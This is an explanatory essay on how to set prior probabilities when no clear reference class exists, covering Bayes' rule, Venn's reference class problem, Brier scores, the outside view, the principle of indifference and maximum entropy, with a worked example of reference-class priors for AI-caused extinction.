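# Choosing prior probabilities when no reference class is available

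## What is a prior probability, and when is a reference class missing?

A prior probability, or prior, is how likely someone takes a claim to be before considering a particular piece of evidence. A doctor has a prior for a disease before seeing the test result, and a juror has one for guilt before hearing the next witness. The usual way to get a prior is to find a set of similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class, and look up how often the outcome occurred among them. That frequency is the base rate. But many claims have no agreed set of similar cases, and people who reason about them still need a prior. How they should choose it is one part of what philosophers call the problem of the priors, the question of what rules a prior has to obey.

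### Probability as a degree of belief

In most of this literature, a probability describes how strongly someone believes a claim, given what they know. A patient either has a disease or does not, so a probability of 0.3 that this patient has it cannot describe the patient alone. The logician Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that by degree of probability "we really mean, or ought to mean, degree of belief" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*). The statistician Bruno de Finetti later tied the idea to betting by treating someone's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone whose price for such a bet on rain is 30 cents has a degree of belief of 0.3 in rain.

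Taken literally, the betting definition doesn't work well for people who refuse to bet, or for bets that affect their own outcome. For example, a large enough bet on sleeping well tonight can keep the gambler awake. The usual fix is to ask only what price the person considers fair, whether or not they would actually bet.

Bets also show why degrees of belief should fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its denial. This person would pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets wins, so the person spends $105 to get back $100. Probabilities that obey the rules avoid this guaranteed loss and are called coherent. Coherence is a fairly weak requirement, though, since 75% and 25% would be coherent,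 and so would 2% and 98%.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes, gives the step from a prior to a posterior, which is the probability of the claim once the evidence is in. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. Then:

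posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of the claim unchanged.

Suppose the prior is 1 in 1,000 and the likelihood ratio is 50. The evidence multiplies the odds by 50, from 1:999 to 50:999. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. The evidence made the claim nearly fifty times more probable, but the claim is still very likely false. With a prior of 1 in 10, the same evidence would have raised the odds from 1:9 to 50:9, a probability of about 85%.

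The odds form follows from the more familiar version of the theorem, in which the posterior equals the prior times the probability of the evidence given the claim, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Dividing this equation for the claim by the same equation for its denial cancels the overall probability of the evidence. This helps because that probability is usually the hardest term to estimate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*.

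Two coherent people who agree on the likelihood ratio but still disagree about the claim must therefore have started from different priors. Scientists often design experiments so that everyone can agree on how probable each result would be under each hypothesis. Any disagreement that remains after such an experiment is about the prior.

### A prior already contains knowledge

In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1995) defines prior information as whatever the reasoner knows apart from the data now under analysis. The word "prior" is therefore misleading in suggesting a mind that knows nothing yet. Nor does prior information have to come earlier in time. A scientist may collect data and then, before analysing it, learn something surprising that changes how the analysis should go. This is prior information, although it came after the data, because it is not part of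 the data.

He illustrates this with a factory that has eleven machines making widgets. Ten produce one defective widget in six, and the eleventh, the bad machine, produces one in three. Each machine's output sits in its own unlabelled box, and an inspector picks a box without knowing which machine filled it. The prior probability that the box came from the bad machine is 1 in 11, or odds of 1 to 10. This prior rests on the inspector's knowledge of how many machines there are and how many are bad.

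Now the inspector tests widgets from the box. A defective widget is twice as probable from the bad machine (1/3 against 1/6), so it doubles the odds that the box came from that machine. A good widget multiplies those odds by 4/5. After one defective widget the odds are 2 to 10, a probability of 1 in 6. That probability is the posterior after the first widget and the prior for the second. As Jaynes put it, "one man's prior probability is another man's posterior probability". If the box is large and the first four widgets are all defective, the odds reach 16 to 10, a 62% probability that the box came from the bad machine.

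So the question "what is your prior for this?" is incomplete unless you specify which evidence is still to be counted. Without that, people can easily count a fact twice. For example, an inspector might start from 1 in 6 because the first widget was defective, then double the odds because of that same widget. This mistake is easy to spot with the machines. It is much harder to spot with a political or scientific claim, where someone's starting number is a blend of everything they have read, and it is unclear which evidence that number already reflects.

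### The easy case: a disease with a known base rate

Medical screening is the standard example of an uncontroversial prior. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* describes a diagnostic test that is positive for 95% of infected people and 2% of uninfected people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in the population has the infection. Among 100,000 people, 100 are infected, and 95 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 who are not infected, 1,998 also test positive. So 95 of the 2,093 positive results are correct, and a person drawn at random who tests positive has about a 4.5% chance of being infected. At a clinic where 1 in 10 visitors has the infection, a visitor who tests positive has about an 84% chance of being infected.

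Both inputs came from counting. Researchers surveyed the population to get the base rate, and they measured the test's accuracy by running it on people whose condition they knew. R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, thought Bayes' method was legitimate only when observed frequencies supply the prior, as they do here. For other cases he offered other tools, such as significance tests. On his view, a claim without a base rate has no usable prior.

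### Three ways a case can be hard

People say "there is no reference class" about cases that are hard for quite different reasons.

**The event has no past instances.** During the solar eclipse of 11 August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could never have collected, but the claim was clear, and people could be more or less confident in it. They had no earlier ends of the world to count. Past eclipses are a doubtful substitute, because nobody would have been around to record one that ended the world. By that evening, anyone who had given a probability could have checked it against what happened.

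**Several reference classes disagree.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the example of J. Doe, an American alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive then died during the year, which gives Doe a 0.87% chance of dying. Among the 16.6 million aged 75 or over, about 1.36 million died, which gives 8.2%. If Doe is 80, both figures are correct frequencies for groups that include Doe, but the second is more than nine times the first.

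The narrower group, though it looks like the obvious choice, may still leave out facts about Doe, who could also be a lifelong smoker and a keen swimmer whose parents both lived to 95. No mortality table covers people who are all of those things. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this the reference class problem, which he defines in *The reference class problem is your problem too* as the possibility that a proposition's probability changes with how someone classifies it. In *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, Hájek (2023) sees a problem with the intuitive reply that the right class takes in all the evidence relevant to how long Doe will live, because it is unclear which evidence is relevant unless one already has some probabilities. Whether any class is the right one remains in dispute.

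A claim is **hard to test** if neither the truth nor decisive evidence about it will arrive in time to score the people who judged it. Theories about the origin of the universe are a scientific example. They also have a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic describes. Investigators may be unable to list all the rival theories. Evidence that rules out every listed rival then need not make the surviving theory nearly certain, because an unlisted one might do better.

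The origin of the universe also has no past instances to count, so it lacks both a reference class and an outcome to check against. That is probably why people confuse the two problems, but an outcome can be missing even when there is a reference class. Suppose a person drawn at random from the population tests positive for the infection, moves abroad the next day and never sees a doctor about it again. The prior is as good as a prior can be and the posterior is 4.5%, but nobody will ever find out whether this person was infected. The missing outcome removes a way of checking whether the person who supplied the number is good at estimating probabilities, but it doesn't make the prior any worse.

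### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Once outcomes are known, probabilities can be scored in standard ways. Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the claims turn out true. When a well-calibrated person gives claims a probability of 80%, about 80% of them come true. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't; some studies measure a related quantity, discrimination. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

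Three hypothetical forecasters each estimate the chance of rain on the same ten days, five with cloudy mornings and five with clear ones.

| | Days with rain | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cloudy mornings | 4 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Five clear mornings | 1 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated because she said 50% on ten days and it rained on five of them. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella, because she gives the same number every day. Her forecast always differs from the outcome by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who knows only the overall base rate will be calibrated but uninformative in the same way.

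Ben is just as well calibrated, since it rained on four of his five 80% days and one of his five 20% days, but he also separates the days when rain is more likely from the days when it is less likely. His gap is 0.2 on eight days and 0.8 on two, so the squared gaps add up to 1.6 and average 0.16. Carla separates the days as Ben does but is overconfident. She is exactly right on eight days and completely wrong on two, for an average of 0.20. She scores better than Anna even though her calibration is the worst of the three.

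The scores can be split exactly into parts. All three forecasters start with a penalty of 0.25 because rain and no rain were equally common. For Ben and Carla, the penalty falls by 0.09 for resolution, the squared distance between how often it rained on each kind of morning (80% or 20%) and how often it rained overall (50%). Carla's penalty then rises by 0.04 for poor calibration, the squared distance between her forecast of 100% and the true 80%, or her forecast of 0% and the true 20%.

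Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a real forecaster. Even one who correctly gave an 80% chance of rain on each of five independent days would see rain on exactly four of them only 41% of the time. Scores from different studies can also be on different scales. Brier's original formula adds the squared gap for the event not happening, which doubles every figure here.

None of these measures works without a record of when it rained. For a hard-to-test claim, there is no record of the outcome, only of the person's score on other questions. Only experiments can settle whether a good score on those questions carries over to hard-to-test claims, and whether training can improve it.

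## How does the choice of reference class change the prior?

The Victorian logician John Venn explained the reference class problem with an imaginary man, John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. An insurer wants to know how likely Smith is to survive another year. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three groups, so the insurer's prior could be 98%, 90% or 20%.

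Statistics about different groups can all be true and still give different probabilities for a man who belongs to every group. Venn pointed out that statements about every member of a group don't cause this problem. If no man with this cancer lives five years, then Smith won't, and no other true statement about men or about residents of India can contradict that.

### Nested and overlapping classes

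Sometimes one class contains another, as Englishmen are men and men are animals. Venn thought conflicts between such classes were fairly mild. Nobody would estimate Smith's chances from the death rate of all animals, because most animals have little in common with him. Narrower classes resemble him more but have fewer members, until only Smith is left. Venn advised ignoring Smith's rarer attributes one by one, which makes the class larger but less like him, until it has enough people to give a stable rate.

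Chance affects the observed rate more in a small class than in a large one. If the true rate is 30%, the rate in a sample of ten people will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and in a sample of 1,000 by about 1.4. So a narrow class can give a worse estimate for Smith than a broad one, even though its members are more like him.

Choosing a reference class is harder when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). The two classes then support opposite answers about whether Smith, who is English and has consumption, should go.

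The two rates are compatible with any rate of harm among English consumptives, from 0% to 100%. Suppose there are 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives, with 100 people in both groups. Madeira harms 900 of the English and helps the other 100, and it helps 900 of the consumptives and harms the other 100. The English consumptives could be the 100 English people whom Madeira helps, in which case it harms none of them, or the 100 consumptives whom it harms, in which case it harms them all.

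Rates for overlapping classes are occasionally more informative together than separately. In a puzzle devised by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen and later adapted by Renée Bolinger, 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout. The chance that he paid seems to be 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class. But nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers, and only ten people paid, so one payer must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so he certainly paid. The totals usually don't settle the question, but it is worth checking them before arguing about the right class.

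Venn noticed that an insurance company could tolerate the Madeira conflict. It could charge English consumptives either the English rate or the consumptive rate, and its books would balance in the long run, at least until English consumptives discovered that registering as consumptives was cheaper. But Smith has to decide whether to go to Madeira, and an average that is accurate over many customers doesn't tell him what will happen to him.

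### Do other accounts of probability avoid the problem?

Frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in some class, faces the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Hájek argued that rival accounts have their own versions of it.

The classical account, associated with Laplace, defines a probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the claim is true. That share depends on how one divides the cases. Logical accounts treat a probability as the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, so the number changes with the evidence and, in the systems of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, with the language that describes it. Propensity theorists treat a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so they have to specify the set-up. John Smith can be described as "a man of thirty" or "a man of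 thirty with cancer", and the tendency to die within the year differs between the two descriptions.

Subjectivists, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, can avoid the reference class problem if they require only coherence, because then no class has any special authority. Hájek objects that this leaves unclear why a degree of belief should guide anyone's actions, and he calls accounts that avoid the problem this way "no-theory" theories of probability. Subjectivists who also require beliefs to match known frequencies can answer this objection better, but they must then say which frequencies, so they face the reference class problem again.

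The same dispute came up in medicine. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors interpret probabilities in individual cases as credences, or degrees of belief, because this avoids some important problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this doesn't solve the real problem, because someone still has to decide which objective considerations should count for a given patient.

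Hájek's own proposal is to treat conditional probability as basic. Textbooks usually start with the probability of a single claim and then define the probability of A given B as a ratio:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Hájek starts from conditional probabilities. There is a probability that Smith dies given that he is a man of thirty, and another given that he has cancer. The two don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different facts. Asking for the probability that he dies without giving a condition is like asking how fast a train passenger is moving without saying relative to what. Hájek says this view dissolves the "metaphysical" reference class problem, which is the problem of what Smith's probability of dying really is.

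He concedes that an "epistemological" problem remains, because the insurer has to set one premium and so must pick one of these conditional probabilities to act on. The natural choice is the probability given everything the insurer knows about Smith. But, as with J. Doe, no table covers people who share all those facts, so the insurer needs another way to estimate that probability from the available frequencies.

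### Rules for choosing a class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is close to Venn's advice, and it works reasonably well for nested classes with plenty of data. It doesn't specify how many members a class needs before its statistics count as reliable. It also doesn't settle the case of English consumptives in Madeira. Reichenbach accepted this. He thought such cases had no formal solution and that the only option was to collect data on people who belong to both classes.

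Causal knowledge often helps when the statistics don't settle which reference class to use. Venn admitted that anyone forced to advise Smith would use the rate for consumptives, since the state of a man's lungs probably affects his health more than his birthplace does. This is sensible, but it relies on knowledge that isn't in either set of figures.

Relevant facts don't have to be causes. At the Cosmos Club in Washington, a white woman once handed the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were. Wearing a uniform doesn't cause someone to be an attendant, but every attendant wore one and Franklin didn't, so she should have concluded that he wasn't an attendant, whatever the figures for race. The philosopher Wesley Salmon turned this kind of reasoning into a standard for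 a good reference class, which is that no further division of the class should change the rate. Checking this takes a lot of data because it means trying the possible divisions.

Knowing how something works can also change what to count. Someone forecasting a share price gets little from the average of past prices. If they think the price moves up and down in random steps, they will look at the size of past steps instead. This approach is much weaker for an unprecedented claim, because disagreement about the claim often comes from disagreement about what would cause it.

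In 2009 the law professor Edward Cheng proposed that courts compare reference classes the way statisticians compare models. He discussed the case of Charles Shonubi, a heroin courier arrested at Kennedy Airport in New York. Shonubi's sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier trips, which nobody had measured. The government estimated the amount using data on other Nigerian couriers caught at the same airport. But Shonubi was also a toll collector, and nothing in the statistics justifies defining the class by nationality rather than occupation. Cheng argued that a court doesn't need to find the perfect class and only has to compare the classes that the two sides propose.

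One standard tool is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of estimated rates in the model, and L is the probability of the observed data under the model. A lower score is better. Splitting a class in two adds one rate, which raises the score by 2, so the split is worthwhile only if it increases ln L by more than 1.

For example, suppose an outcome happened in 30 of 100 past cases. Ten of those cases share some feature with the new case, and the outcome happened in four of them. The prior could be 30%, based on all 100 cases, or 40%, based on the ten. Splitting off the ten raises ln L by only 0.25, so choosing by AIC gives the broad class and a prior of 30%. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the gain is 2.5, and choosing by AIC gives the narrow class and a prior of 40%.

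This improves on Venn's trade-off between similarity and numbers by putting it into a formula, but the formula is still a choice. Another common one, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises extra rates more heavily in large samples, and with these 1,000 cases it would keep the broad class. Both formulas need past outcomes to fit, so they can help a court choose between groups of couriers, but they can't be used when the outcome has never happened and nobody agrees on which cases resemble it.

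### Why many predictions are easier than one

Roth and Tolbert (2025) found that the reference class problem gets easier for someone who makes many predictions and sees how they turn out. This is surprising because a hospital that predicts outcomes for thousands of patients seems to face the problem thousands of times. Two statistical models could fit everything the hospital has checked and still disagree about many patients.

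They argue that the cases on which two models disagree form a new reference class. Suppose two models predict whether patients will return to hospital within twelve weeks. For a fifth of the patients, model A gives 30% and model B gives 10%. The hospital looks up past patients who fit this pattern and finds that 24% returned. So A was 6 points too high for this group and B was 14 points too low. Changing both predictions to 24% for this group removes the disagreement and improves both models' Brier scores.

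The general version goes like this:

1. Choose a margin, such as 5 percentage points, and collect all the cases where the two models differ by more than that.
2. Separate the cases where A is higher from the cases where B is higher. At least one of these two groups contains half or more of the disagreements.
3. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than 5 points. Whatever the true rate is, at least one model must be wrong by more than 2.5 points on average.
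4. Correct that model using the outcomes in the group, then start again with the remaining disagreements.

As long as the models disagree often, each correction lowers a model's Brier score by at least a minimum amount. A Brier score can't go below zero, so the process has to end. Roth and Tolbert give an example in which both models start with Brier scores of 0.1 or less and the user wants them to agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases. Ignoring constant factors, this takes about 800 rounds and up to 34,000 records. A computer can run the rounds in seconds.

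So a hospital never has to choose between two equally well-supported models that disagree about a large share of its patients. But any one patient may still be among the 5% on whom the models disagree. Even where the models agree, they have been checked only against groups, so the probability for a particular patient may be far from what a better reference class would give. The method also needs known outcomes, so it can't yet settle a disagreement about a single unprecedented event, because the new reference class has only one member and its outcome is still unknown.

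### The outside view and the inside view

Some psychologists would say that people worry too much about finding the perfect reference class, since the more common mistake is to use none at all. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, makes the best-known case for this. It distinguishes the inside view, which predicts from the details of the case and the plan for it, from the outside view, which predicts from how similar cases turned out.

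In 1976, Kahneman joined a project in Israel to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone on the team to write down how long the rest would take. The estimates were around two years. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from a similar stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The project took eight more years.

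The expert knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. Kahneman and Lovallo think this is typical. People tend to see the problem in front of them as unique, so they don't look for statistics on similar ones, and they base their forecast on a plan in which few things go wrong. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that if people apply both methods with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

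*From Nobel Prize to project management* describes reference class forecasting, a procedure in which planners forecast a project's results from those of comparable past projects. In 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged planners to use it alongside traditional methods, especially for non-routine projects. Studies of forecasting tournaments also link using comparison classes with better accuracy.

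The curriculum story is one anecdote, and it is an easy case for the outside view because there were plenty of earlier teams and an expert who knew them. Nobody on the team seems to have argued that curriculum projects were the wrong comparison, and only an odd set of projects would have brought the estimate back down to two years.

Critics worry more about cases where the comparisons differ a lot. One side proposes a class that gives a high probability, the other answers with a class that gives a low one, and each accuses the other of ignoring the outside view. People call this "reference class tennis". The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that people also use the phrase "outside view" to end conversations, because someone who says intuitive objections are untrustworthy no longer has to answer them.

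### A worked example with several classes

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff used many reference classes to set a prior for the claim that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most tasks) will cause human extinction by 2070. His priors ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. He offered them as starting points for people to adjust, and they shouldn't be read as estimates of the risk today.

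These are his averages for a fifty-year period:

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a much more capable species appears | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Extinction caused by earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Extrapolation from AI incidents so far | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Other known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
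| All classes, weighted | 3.8% | 0.032% |

The two overall averages differ by a factor of more than a hundred, although they use the same classes. An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are, so the largest ones dominate it. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so very small estimates pull it down a long way. For 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. (Freitas-Groff averages odds for the geometric column, which makes little difference at low probabilities. He also replaces zeros, since a single zero would make the whole mean zero. This can push a geometric mean above the arithmetic one, as in the row on AI incidents.)

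His weights also affect the prior. He gave the most weight to the class of newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and much less to the others. He reduced the weight of estimates that largely repeated each other, but otherwise relied on judgment about which classes were informative. Averaging avoids choosing a single class, but someone still has to decide which classes to include and how much weight to give each.

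The highest estimates come from what happened after humans arrived, when about 67% of the genera (groups of related species) of large animals died out. Freitas-Groff also estimated the average effect of an intelligent newcomer. There are four genera of great apes, and as far as he knew only humans had caused extinctions on this scale, so he divided 67% by four and got 17%, close to the top of his overall range. Dividing by all 72 genera of primates gave 0.9%. All three estimates are based on the same event and differ only in which animals count as similar to humans.

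The prior also depends on which continents are used. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62% to 80% of large animals died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Someone who expects AI to arrive suddenly could reasonably use the rates from the Americas and Australia, while someone who expects a gradual arrival could use those from Africa and Eurasia.

The lowest estimates come from asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and other threats for which researchers have some data or physical evidence. None of these estimates exceeds 0.06% over fifty years. Freitas-Groff included them because people argue that AI could also cause extinction, and because killing every human is difficult by any means. He suspected that they were too low for AI, since an asteroid doesn't pursue goals. But they might be too high, because there is better evidence that these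 other threats could cause extinction than there is for AI.

Earlier inventions look like the most natural class, but none has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. Few people would accept zero as the prior for the next invention, so Freitas-Groff used a standard formula that starts from an even chance and lowers the probability with each harmless invention. After n inventions and no extinctions, it gives 1/(2 + 2n), so ten inventions would give 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. He got 4.5% for the first ten years after an invention when he grouped threatening inventions into categories, but 0.5% when he counted them separately, a ninefold difference from the same historical record.

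In a comment on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader suggested another reference class, the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared, because they competed with us more directly than mammoths did. Freitas-Groff had already considered this class. He thought perhaps one species out of about eighteen had died out because of us, but that the evidence was too unclear to give a number, so he left the class out and gave more weight to the general species class. He also said his own final probabilities were higher than the priors in his survey.

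Critics of the outside view can point to all of this, and Freitas-Groff agreed that there was a lot of room for reference class tennis. He still thought the exercise was useful. Some classes are more plausible than others, and listing them shows what someone has to believe to reach a given number. The only class that gave him an extinction probability well above 50% was the loss of large animals to humans, taken without dividing by the other apes. Someone who starts from 60% therefore has to explain why AI is more like the arrival of humans than like any of the alternatives, and someone who starts from 0.01% has to explain why it is more like an asteroid. Both explanations will depend on details about AI, so the choice of class depends on the inside view.

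## Can a formal rule supply the prior?

If the choice of reference class rests on judgment, a rule that needs no reference class would be useful. It would turn what someone knows into a prior, so two people with the same information would always get the same number. Jaynes (1968) held in *Prior Probabilities* that scientific priors have to meet this standard and that personal opinion belongs to psychology. Several rules are meant to meet this standard.

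### Equal probabilities

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference. If there are n possibilities and no known reason to favour any of them, each gets a probability of 1/n. The rule needs only a list of possibilities, and it works well for dice and cards.

A formal rule can even predict experimental results. Suppose someone drops a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart. If every distance from the needle's center to the nearest line and every angle is equally likely, the needle crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 32%. People have tried this many times, with results close to that figure.

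Giving every possibility on a list the same probability can give different answers depending on how the list is written. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, repeat an example from Glenn Shafer about whether there is life in orbit around the star Sirius. If the list is "life" and "no life", the probability of life is 1/2. If it is "life", "planets without life" and "no planets", the probability is 1/3. If it is "only microbes", "something larger" and "no life", the probability is 2/3.

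Kass and Wasserman don't consider this a serious problem in practice, because scientists can usually judge which level of detail is meaningful. That seems right for a well-understood experiment but is less convincing for Sirius, where someone who could defend one list over the others would already know something about how often planets have life.

The best-known example comes from van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes iron cubes with sides up to 2 cm long. What is the probability that a cube's side is at most 1 cm?

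| Quantity treated as uniform | Possible range | Range for a side of at most 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes. They differ because equal steps in length produce unequal steps in volume. Increasing a cube's side from 0 to 1 cm adds 1 cm³, while increasing it from 1 to 2 cm adds 7 cm³.

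Even if length is the natural quantity for a cube, other cases have no obvious choice. In an example from Richard von Mises, a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. If the amount of water is uniformly distributed, the probability that at least half the mixture is water is 50%. The probability is 10% if the ratio of wine to water is uniform between 1/9 and 9, and 90% if the ratio of water to wine is uniform over the same range.

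Most commentators say that such problems are badly posed and have no answer until someone specifies which quantity is uniform. Van Fraassen objects that this gives up the principle, because its whole purpose was to fill in what the problem leaves out. In *Simplicity and indifference* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz says that the principle gives equal priors to propositions that are similar in a certain respect, and that the tricky part is explaining which respect counts.

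### Jaynes's symmetries and Bertrand's paradox

Jaynes thought people had given up on these problems too early. He proposed being indifferent between problems instead of between events. If two versions of a problem differ only in something the problem leaves unspecified, such as the unit of length, they should get the same answer. This requirement sometimes leaves only one prior.

It partly helps with the cube factory. If the unit of length makes no difference, the prior has to be proportional to 1/length, and this prior gives the same answer for side, area and volume. For cubes with sides between 0.5 and 2 cm, the probability of a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2 on all three descriptions. But van Fraassen's factory has no minimum size, so the rule puts infinite weight on tiny cubes and gives no answer.

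Jaynes's main test case was a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the late 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord (a straight line across the circle) at random. What is the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand gave three answers:

- **1/3.** Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose the other end uniformly on the circumference. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if it ends on the arc opposite.
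- **1/2.** Choose the chord's distance from the centre uniformly. The chord is longer than a side if it passes within half a radius of the centre.
- **1/4.** Choose the chord's midpoint uniformly over the area of the circle. It has to fall inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, imagined someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The problem doesn't give the circle's size or position, so if it has a definite answer, the answer can't depend on either. He worked out what this implies:

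1. A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses any larger circle around it with the same centre. If the midpoints of the chords follow the same pattern in both circles, the probability that a midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre of a circle of radius R must be (r/R)^q, for some positive number q.
2. The chord is longer than a side when r is less than R/2, so the answer is (1/2)^q. Bertrand's 1/2 corresponds to q = 1 and his 1/4 to q = 2. The method that gives 1/3 doesn't have this form, so it drops out.
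3. Now move the circle slightly. The same straw has a different midpoint in the new circle, but the probability of any given set of straws should stay the same. This is possible only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction. Jaynes explained the match by pointing out that someone who can't reliably hit the circle certainly can't produce one pattern of chords on it and a different pattern on a circle next to it.

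Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, objects that Jaynes's choice to toss straws already determines how the chord is chosen. Suppose someone instead throws a dart with a straw attached, then turns the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. The dart stays where it is when the circle moves, so requiring that position not matter now makes equal areas equally probable, which gives 1/4. Or suppose someone spins a needle at the centre, walks in that direction to the edge, and spins again to choose the direction of the chord. The circle's size and position don't affect the angles, and the same kind of argument gives 1/3. All three of Bertrand's answers are therefore compatible with Jaynes's symmetries.

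*The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives a proof that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle of indifference. On this account, the principle requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference. A huge number of distributions meet that requirement, so the principle narrows the options but doesn't always leave just one.

Another response is that Bertrand treated several problems as one, and that each has its own answer. Louis Marinoff made the best-known attempt to resolve the paradox this way, but Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that it fails too.

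Drory seems right about the logic. Jaynes made a real prediction about straws, but it depended on knowing that the chords came from straws and that the thrower had poor aim. Jaynes wrote that "complete ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior until someone specifies which changes leave the problem the same. Nobody knows enough about how life starts to list such changes for Sirius.

### Maximum entropy

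Often someone knows a little more than a list of possibilities. Jaynes's rule for this case is to take all the distributions that fit the known facts and choose the one with the highest entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally probable, so with no extra facts, choosing the prior with the highest entropy gives the same answer as the principle of indifference.

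Suppose all we know about a die is that its throws average 4.5, whereas a fair die's average 3.5. Maximum entropy gives:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before. A die that shows only fours and fives, equally often, also averages 4.5, but nothing we know rules out the other faces. Jaynes also had a counting argument. Of all the long sequences of throws that average 4.5, the overwhelming majority have frequencies close to those in the table. (This counts every sequence once, so it is the principle of indifference again, applied to sequences.)

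The extra facts have to be what Jaynes called testable, meaning that one can check whether any proposed distribution agrees with them. "The average is 4.5" is testable. His example of an untestable fact is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might be greater than 100. This could be relevant if Jones is wise, but there is no way to put it into the formula. Much of what people know about unprecedented events is untestable in the same way.

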